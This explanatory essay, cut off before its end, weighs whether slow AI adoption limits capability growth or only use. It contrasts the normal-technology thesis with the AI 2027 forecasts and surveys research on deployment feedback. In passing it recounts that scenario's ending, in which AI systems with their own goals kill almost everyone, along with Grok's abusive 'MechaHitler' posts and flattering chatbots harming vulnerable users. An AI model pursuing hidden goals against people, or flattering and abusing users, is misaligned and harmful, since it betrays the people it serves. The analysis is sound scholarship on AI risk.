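# Does slow adoption of AI limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or only how fast they are used?

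## The two positions and the stages between invention and use

Artificial intelligence can advance by getting better at tasks or by being used more. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have argued in public over how much slow adoption holds back capabilities. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and the researcher Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology thesis, which is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive over decades, as electricity's did. The other group, the short-timeline forecasters, thinks AI that matches top humans at nearly everything is likely within about a decade. Its main members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Both groups expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually for now, but they disagree about whether that also limits what the systems can do.

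### How laboratories build a frontier model

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Engineers start with a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct text more probable. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is poor at carrying a task through. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The laboratory then tests the model and releases it, as a chat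 application or as a service that other companies' software can call.

Staff often have a model before customers do. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its public date of 7 April. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so a customer's correction improves the model only if the laboratory collects it and trains on it. Deployment feedback is information of this kind, from failures and outcomes in real use.

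Two meanings of "capability" cause confusion throughout the dispute. Model capability is what a trained model can do when someone tests it. Application capability is what a finished product can do reliably in a real setting, given that setting's rules, data and consequences of error.

### Four stages, with software as the example

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish invention (developing new methods), innovation (building products), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a technology) and diffusion (its spread through society). In later versions they divide the process into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and structural adaptation. Each stage has speed limits, which are factors outside the model that cap how fast the stage can go. Narayanan's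 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, follows software engineering through all four stages.

Invention here means developing better language models, which have improved rapidly at writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that herding limits invention. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and its cost can also hold research back. The argument about invention is the thinnest part of their case, and none of these limits depends on how slowly customers adopt AI.

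Innovation turns a model into something a worker can use. Programmers, for example, mostly work with coding agents rather than a bare language model. These products let a model read files, run programs and revise its own code. The main limit is reliability, because a system that succeeds on most attempts may still fail too unpredictably for anyone to leave it unsupervised. Much of the knowledge that would help is unwritten and held inside organisations, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to acquire it slowly, sector by sector and sometimes company by company.

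In early adoption, people find out what the product is good for. Programmers at first mostly tried "vibe coding", which means asking for a program in plain words and accepting more or less whatever comes back. They have since learned that this is a bad way to make production software and have worked out more careful routines. The speed of this stage depends on how quickly people learn and, where mistakes are serious, on safety. Counts of users can mislead at this stage because they don't show how much each person uses the product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

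Structural adaptation is the reorganisation of work around the technology, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in software. He speculates that cheap code will make it sensible to tailor software to each team instead of selling one program to billions, and that development may move from software companies to the firms that use the software. The historical model is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power, left the rest of the factory unchanged, and gained little. The gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which took about 40 years and changed how they hired and trained workers. Organisations, laws and norms limit structural adaptation because they change slowly.

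In the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for models, uplift studies (trials that compare people with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence mainly about invention.

Most of these limits could slow adoption greatly without slowing capability at all. A court that refuses AI-drafted filings, for example, slows adoption but doesn't affect the next training run. Slow adoption would hold back development if developers need failures from real settings to fix their systems, because they would have less of that data. Narayanan puts this bluntly in his slides, where he writes that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. But the original essay doesn't depend on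 this point. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that their argument for slow impact applies even if progress in methods can be sped up arbitrarily. So a reader could accept all the points about factories and work habits and still expect capability to grow quickly.

### The position behind *AI 2027*

That is roughly what the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean expect in *AI 2027*, which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote to make it more readable. As Lifland retold the plot in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI systems get better mainly at coding through 2026, and by early that year they make software progress in AI 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding entirely. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, comes about a year after coding is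 automated. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down a little and its systems turn out to share their makers' aims.

The forecasters expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research (usually called recursive self-improvement). Until then, their account is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. When AI takes over one part of the research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up only modestly. The sharp acceleration begins when no part has to wait for a human.

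The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never a consensus forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

### The exchange from April 2025 to November 2026

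*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and *AI as Normal Technology* happened to follow two weeks later. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published the same month, Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan soon reached the crux of their disagreement. Cotra asked what would follow if skills from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, transferred to messier work where data is hard to collect. Narayanan answered that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the speed-limit thesis, as would truly convincing simulations.

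Alexander replied for the forecasters that summer in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Alexander argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. The adopters that matter most in the scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military, and the laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. Alexander also thought that the prediction of decades-long learning loops assumed, without justification, that AI could never become able to learn from fewer examples.

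In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander had mostly talked past them, and declined to answer point by point. They did argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. Their core claim is that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, at the end of a long causal chain, and they described this claim as very weak, almost a tautology. A claim that weak about how AI has its impact can't show that capability will grow slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their slow timelines don't depend on capability growth stalling.

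The two sides then wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It grew out of a July workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. They all agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about whether a laboratory can build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because building strong AGI requires a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Their argument now relies largely on this claim, which it could have done without in April.

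In July 2026, in the keynote on software and jobs at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes. In the *AI as Normal Technology* transcript, Narayanan also calls recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab. Ten months earlier, the guide had said the field was nowhere close to it. The term can mean anything from an automated search through small design changes to a replacement for the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. Narayanan expects near-term gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and regards creativity as much further off. The position has therefore shifted, but less than it first appears.

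Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while the pace of human and organisational change limits how fast society transforms, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement directly. On the same day, the forecasters published their most urgent forecast yet.

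### The forecasters' dates

In the joint statement, *AI 2027*'s three main authors each gave a median date for strong AGI, the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. All three had moved their dates later since April.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

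During 2026 the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

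In their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. This milestone is close to strong AGI, though the wording differs. A year earlier, the three medians ranged from 2030 to 2035.

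The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, and their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast deserves attention, but the date remains uncertain, since the group's median estimates moved years later in 2025 and then quickly moved earlier again in 2026.

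### What the public would see

Most people judge AI by the products they use and by what happens to jobs, and both depend on adoption. In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worried that companies might use their AI almost entirely for further AI research. They would earn enough to keep operating but wouldn't bother to perfect products such as a personal assistant, which is hard to build now but would be easy after an explosive rise in capability. Outsiders would see little change until a very flexible system arrived all at once, perhaps within a few years, leaving policymakers too little time to respond.

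Narayanan thought this unlikely, since much of the learning has to happen through deployment. If that is right, the public will first see most new abilities in a weak, error-prone form and will have time to react. Cotra asked how Narayanan would respond if a look inside the companies showed AI systems working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Both supported rules that would make such information public. In the Asterisk statement, both camps asked for companies to report capability trends and safety incidents quickly, whether or not strong AGI is near.

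## The charge that slow adoption is mistaken for slow capability growth

The forecasters' biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over recursive self-improvement. Alexander's reply also made a narrower objection, that the two had watched the wrong adopters. They saw AI creeping into hospitals and courts and forecast decades of gradual change, although the companies building AI have no need to wait for a hospital. Neither Alexander nor Cotra laid this out as a formal argument, but between them they supply every step:

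1. The evidence that AI spreads slowly comes from cautious, regulated sectors.
2. Laboratories produce new capability, and they don't need those sectors' data, money or permission to do it.
3. The actors who matter most are the laboratories, governments and militaries, and they adopt AI early.
4. Therefore capability can grow much faster than AI spreads through society.

### How far each premise holds

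Premise 1 rests on a list of about 50 systems that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques and that none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of the delay to safety, because complex models are hard to check in advance and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require checks.

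In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander argues that these systems are outdated technology from the 2010s. A hospital that wanted one had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to install it and send its doctors on training courses. Chatbots need none of this, so doctors and lawyers just started using them, often against their employers' rules. Alexander also thinks that aggressive adopters set the pace, and they can be very aggressive. Shortly before he wrote, the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

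Still, premise 1 is too strong, because some of the evidence for slow adoption comes from people who face no regulatory barrier. ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and find that hardly anyone uses it. But the conclusion doesn't depend on premise 1, because the laboratories could still move quickly even if every ordinary customer were slow to adopt AI.

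Premise 2 matters much more, and its three parts, on permission, data and money, are not equally secure. The part about permission is the easiest to defend, since nothing in particular stops a laboratory from using its latest models at once. The part about data depends on Alexander's expectation that AI will learn from far fewer examples than it needs now. Alexander says little about money. Cotra feared that companies would neglect their products, but expected them to do enough to keep investors excited for the next funding round, so she accepted that somebody outside has to pay. Narayanan agreed that some executives had this strategy, but thought the market had forced them into far more product work than they had hoped. A laboratory can therefore plausibly manage without hospitals' money, but it is much less clear that it can manage without customers.

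The best evidence for premise 3 concerns the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. For governments, Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, though such a survey doesn't show what they used it for. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, so the two sides haven't really debated it. Only the laboratories' own use feeds directly back into capability, while use by governments and armies matters for what happens afterwards. Alexander also expects fast capability growth to speed up adoption eventually, with a laboratory using superintelligent AI to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

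The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, but it is only that capability *can* grow faster than diffusion. A laboratory that doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI may still have to wait for chips or good ideas.

### The last job and the first explosive consequence

Cotra made a related point using the distinction in logic between universal questions, which are about every case, and existential questions, which are about at least one. "When will AI have replaced every last job?" is a universal question, so the answer depends on the most conservative adopters in medicine and law. Cotra cares more about the existential question of where the first explosive consequence will appear.

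The last job will go when the last user puts AI to serious work, but the first drastic consequence could come around the time the first user does. We can study slow hospitals to learn about the last users, but we learn almost nothing about the first ones that way. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly care about economic transformation, whose timing is closer to that of the last users. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay from AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the weakest sector will hold back long-run growth. Both sides could therefore be right about the dates they have in mind.

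Cotra was especially worried about illegitimate and harmful uses, because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them the way they restrain helpful ones. Narayanan asked for specific cases, and they settled on engineered pandemics, against which Narayanan thinks the world's defences are terrible even without AI. Cotra then imagined a trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials, and hoped that earlier tests would give some warning. But if the evidence were compelling, and freely downloadable models were not competitive with the best ones, Narayanan could see "some version of a pause being warranted".

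This is a large concession, because nobody in the imagined case has adopted anything, and the trial has measured only what a model can help a novice do. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor were advising readers to worry less about the speed of capability development, because benefits and risks arise at deployment. That advice is reasonable when harm requires many users, but when one user is enough, deployment may come only days after the capability, so the speed of development matters again.

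The quantifier point is about consequences, however, and doesn't show that capability will grow quickly. It is relevant to capability growth only when the early adopter is an AI laboratory, whose use of AI may help it build better AI.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Whether Alexander's charge fits the normal-technology thesis depends on what the thesis is. The original essay defends slow impact "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and it also argues in one section that the external world limits the speed of AI innovation. These claims are consistent, though they seem to conflict, because the essay uses "innovation" to mean building products, and methods can advance quickly while products lag behind.

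They didn't keep to this vocabulary for long. In the conversation published the same month, Cotra summarised the idea as a speed limit on AI *development*. Narayanan called the summary mostly correct and then used the phrase too. In May, AI as Normal Technology included the real-world interaction that certain capabilities might require in its list of bottlenecks to progress in the methods themselves. By November 2025 the claim also covered strong AGI. There are three claims here, and the charge affects each differently.

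The charge mostly does not apply to the claim that AI's impact is slow. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might speed up methods without bound, but they would still expect product-building and adoption to happen at human speed. Narayanan also told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Proving that laboratories can improve their models very quickly would therefore not refute the claim. Alexander's point about aggressive adopters does count against it, since a few fast users might be enough to cause a large impact.

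**Application capability needs deployment.** In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning, for example, let programmers collect examples instead of writing out rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some work will remain at the top of the ladder for serious uses that developers can't easily simulate and where errors do a lot of harm. Even social media feeds, which run on increasingly general models, need something like a million lines of other code.

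The charge is partly right. A laboratory that wants an AI programmer or research assistant can use the system in its own work and learn from the failures, even if adoption elsewhere is slow. It can't learn the unwritten habits of a hospital ward this way. How much slow adoption limits capability growth depends on whether skills the AI learns in the laboratory carry over to settings like the ward.

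The charge applies most directly to the claim that strong AGI cannot be built in the lab, provided that claim is about learning. Premise 2 is false if building strong AGI requires a feedback loop with the wider world, but Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong if laboratories can get everything they need internally.

But they sometimes defend the claim by definition instead. In the Asterisk statement they call AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI can outperform one depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, and society shouldn't, so AI can't do that job however capable it is. That restriction does keep AI out of the job, but it doesn't show that AI lacks the skill. A surgeon who loses their licence still knows how to operate. The definition of strong AGI that both camps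 signed in November was about what systems can do and how well they learn, so under that definition a legal ban on AI doctors is irrelevant to whether a laboratory can build one.

In the AI as Normal Technology transcript of a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan still thinks humanlike AI is a very long way off, but the main example is creativity. People seem to build ideas from a few very efficient mental representations and to improve those representations while they work on a problem. Today's AI doesn't, and Narayanan offers this as a hypothesis that needs testing. If it is right, capability may well grow slowly, but the obstacle is an unsolved research problem, and it isn't obvious that having more customers would help to solve it.

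### Chess, translation and sepsis

Narayanan and Kapoor use three examples that show how differently model capability and application capability can be related.

In chess, the model and the application are nearly the same thing. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules and became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. The rules define the game completely, so AlphaZero had nothing left to learn from customers. AI as Normal Technology adds that a language model that plays mediocre chess could still be part of a superhuman product, because the product could download a chess engine and run it. The application would then be more capable than the model, and this improvement doesn't depend on adoption either. Chess shows that capability can grow without diffusion, but it doesn't show that this is common, because few jobs have complete rules and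 an instant, undisputed result.

Translation is a real job in which the gap between model and product is small: Narayanan and Kapoor say that large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation application. But the evidence about the effect on employment is mixed. In the 2025 essay, they named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan said that AI had come close to human parity nearly a decade ago, while the employment of translators had stayed roughly stable. One reason he gave was that there is no limit to how much people might want to translate. If so, stable employment isn't evidence of slow adoption, let alone of slow capability growth, because people could be using machine translation constantly while translators stay busy.

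The third example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, made by the hospital-software company Epic Systems. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan Medical School published a test of it, as MedCity News (2021) reported. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. Yet it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. By those figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

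Epic's information sheet said the tool could tell a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the Michigan result at 63%. Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe another flaw. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool got some of its credit for flagging cases that doctors had already noticed.

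Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a reason AI spreads slowly where safety matters, and Alexander treats hospitals as the prime example of a careful adopter. The facts don't fit either account very well. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before an independent test showed how weak it was, so adoption had outpaced application capability. Epic's own test had measured an easier task, and the model was never very good at the harder one, so this was not a case of a highly capable model failing as a product. The Michigan team discovered the weakness by going through past records. Epic plainly needed real hospital data and a better definition of success, but it is much less clear that it needed hundreds of customers.

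### What slow uptake may reveal about capability

The argument so far has attributed slow adoption to the adopters. But if few firms get much value from AI, perhaps the AI isn't good enough. Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls talk of diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities".

Patel borrows a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points to skilled, enterprising immigrants finding a place in an economy almost immediately, without decades of reorganisation. AI workers of the same ability ought to find it easier still. They could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what they learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a firm could start another copy of a model it had already vetted. If such workers existed, Patel thinks,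 firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Patel estimated that the laboratories' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low for this to be the case, and concluded that the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers. On this view, the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job.

Patel put this to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei describes two fast exponentials, one for capability and another, downstream of it, for diffusion. In his example, individual developers and young startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and managers have to justify spending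 perhaps $50 million and then roll it out to 3,000 developers.

This is good evidence that diffusion lag is real, because everyone in the example is buying the same product. But the same agent may be less useful among a big company's old software than at a startup, and Amodei has an obvious interest in blaming the delay on customers' procedures. A lag of months is also much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei didn't claim that diffusion explained all the missing revenue. When Patel asked about people who say that we are basically at AGI apart from diffusion, Amodei disagreed, saying that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed.

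Both camps can use Patel's argument, but it also creates a problem for each. It gives Narayanan and Kapoor a good reason to distrust benchmarks. Narayanan suggests in the AI as Normal Technology keynote that people who try to deploy AI and fail may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. They complain most often about reliability. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. But if adoption is slow because models aren't good enough, a laboratory that fixed their shortcomings might see its product spread very quickly, and impact would not stay slow if progress were arbitrarily fast. Narayanan also says in the keynote that AI's economic potential already exists and is "not gated by capability", which is hard to reconcile with unreliable models being a main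 reason for weak adoption.

The forecasters can welcome the idea that a sufficiently capable AI would spread as easily as a skilled immigrant finds work. They can also use the revenue test to support their case. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9–10 billion, and if revenue tracks capability, then capability was rising fast. The rest of Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay is harder to reconcile with their forecasts. He thinks models have become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expected, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expected. He expects human-level learning on the job to take perhaps another five to ten years, and he finds it very implausible that automated researchers who can't learn as well as children will work out how to build a machine that can.

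Much therefore depends on whether a laboratory can supply the missing part by itself. Cotra suspects that poor reliability comes from one or two abilities that are still below human level, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. If so, developers might not have to improve reliability one application at a time. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra proposed a test in which a small team would build an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it had to triple-check everything and was far too slow and expensive to sell. Because no customer would have adopted the agent, neither its abilities nor its failings could be attributed to the pace of adoption. Narayanan said that such an agent would be "super convincing", but in April 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could produce one.

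## What AI systems can learn only by being used

Most of what laboratories learn from customers' use of AI systems falls into four kinds: rare failures, knowledge that organisations never write down, judgements of quality where no program can check the answer, and the results of experiments on people and the physical world. Laboratories need this information to make systems reliable, so slow adoption matters less for capability where they can get it from simulations, paid experts or existing records.

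### Failures that small tests miss

Developers usually test a language model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries, and then the public sends it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast the risk at larger scales. For every test query, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave in reply, even if that probability is tiny. They use the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum rises with the number of queries, then extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

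In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model fails on a single query. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it than the copy. About 500 answers are enough to estimate a failure rate near 1 in 10,000.

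So developers don't need to wait for a rare failure to happen to a customer if they know roughly what customers will ask. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble the real ones, which is a real restriction. They suggest that data from a small public trial can help, though people's habits change afterwards. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

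Other failures get past testing because nobody anticipated the situation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. The developers had evidently not expected anyone to chat for more than a handful of turns. But this failure wasn't rare, and a few dozen testers would probably have found it in an evening. The harm that flattering chatbots do to some vulnerable users, which Narayanan and Kapoor say surprised most observers, is harder to catch. It probably builds up over long use, so a short test could easily miss it however many people took part.

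### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what an experienced worker knows about a particular workplace isn't written down. Narayanan told Cotra that programmers won't always have to write special code for every odd case, because a system can learn to handle them. But he expected much of that learning to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Even where records exist, their owners may not share them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention privacy and health-care rules, and Steve Newman adds trade secrets in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

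In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that the shortage is much worse than most people in AI suppose. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few records of people doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed compares today's training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to write code well would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most tasks are now where coding would have been without the internet.

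Paid experts can supply some of the missing knowledge. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, where one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign of how piecemeal progress has become. It also shows that a laboratory can buy this knowledge without waiting for adoption, though a week per failure is slow. Experts can't always explain what they know, but they can often demonstrate it, and a developer can record the demonstration.

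A developer can also work closely with a few customers. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. This is deployment, though it is far from diffusion. If a model can learn most of what is common to each industry from one cooperative firm, slow adoption by the other firms doesn't limit capability much. It is an open question how much firms in an industry have in common.

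### Judgements of quality

No program can determine for certain whether a legal brief is persuasive or whether a customer was satisfied. Developers increasingly use another language model to play the customer, which is cheap and can run as long as needed, but the model doesn't behave much like a real customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tasks from a standard test, in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another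 scored 92.7. The simulators also gave overly generous ratings. The test's automatic check of whether the database ends up in the right state bore little relation to what people thought of the service.

A better model won't necessarily fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). Swapping one simulator for another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulated users also exposed different failures than people did, so a developer who relied on them would spend some effort fixing the wrong things.

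Medicine gives a starker example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. When the models received the whole description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out necessary information. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which cases people would find hard. Today's models would probably do better than the ones tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), but the failure was largely one of communication,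 which an exam score doesn't measure.

These studies weaken the case for simulation, but they offer only modest support for the view that AI has to learn from deployment. The researchers found the problems by recruiting people to play customers or patients, in studies with between a few hundred and about 1,300 participants. A laboratory can do the same before release, and Bean and colleagues recommend it. Role-play has limits, though, because someone pretending to have a headache has less reason to worry, or to lie, than someone who has one.

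### How costly errors slow the feedback loop

Narayanan and Kapoor call the process that joins use to improvement the innovation–diffusion feedback loop. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer releases a system for uses in which people can tolerate its current error rate.
2. People use it, and some record of its failures gets back to the developer.
3. The developer trains or redesigns the system so that it fails less often.
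4. The improvement persuades people to use it more, or for riskier work, where it meets new conditions and fails in new ways.

Narayanan sums this up in slides by saying that adoption limits the speed of innovation, and gives self-driving cars as the example. Newman's version in *Lab vs. Life* is that each new version must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. The original essay makes a slightly weaker claim, that safety limits how much bigger each round can be than the one before.

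Simple arithmetic shows how strong that restriction can be. Suppose a round consists of *n* trials, each with a probability *p* of failure, and each failure does damage *c*. The expected damage is *n* × *p* × *c*. If the public will tolerate expected damage of up to *B* per round, the expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, can be at most *B*/*c*. Failures are much of what the developer learns from. A safer system can go through more trials, but the limit on expected failures stays the same, and it is small when each failure does a lot of damage.

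Suppose, using invented numbers, that people will tolerate ten serious failures a year and that the system needs 100 failures to halve its failure rate. Each halving then takes ten years. Going from one failure in 100 trials to one in 10,000 takes between six and seven halvings, or about 66 years. A system that needed only ten failures per halving would take under seven years, and one that needed a single failure would take eight months. These figures are too pessimistic, because real developers also learn from near misses, corrections and simulations, but they illustrate how the time depends on how many failures people tolerate and how many the system needs in order to improve.

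The cap hardly matters when errors do little harm. Narayanan told Cotra that this explains a lot about which agents work. Tools that research a question and write a report have been more useful than agents that shop, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. He treats the harm from errors as separate from the difficulty of collecting data, though the arithmetic suggests that harmful errors often make data hard to collect.

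### How many trials it takes to show that a system is safe

Even a developer with an excellent system has to convince other people that it is excellent. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*.

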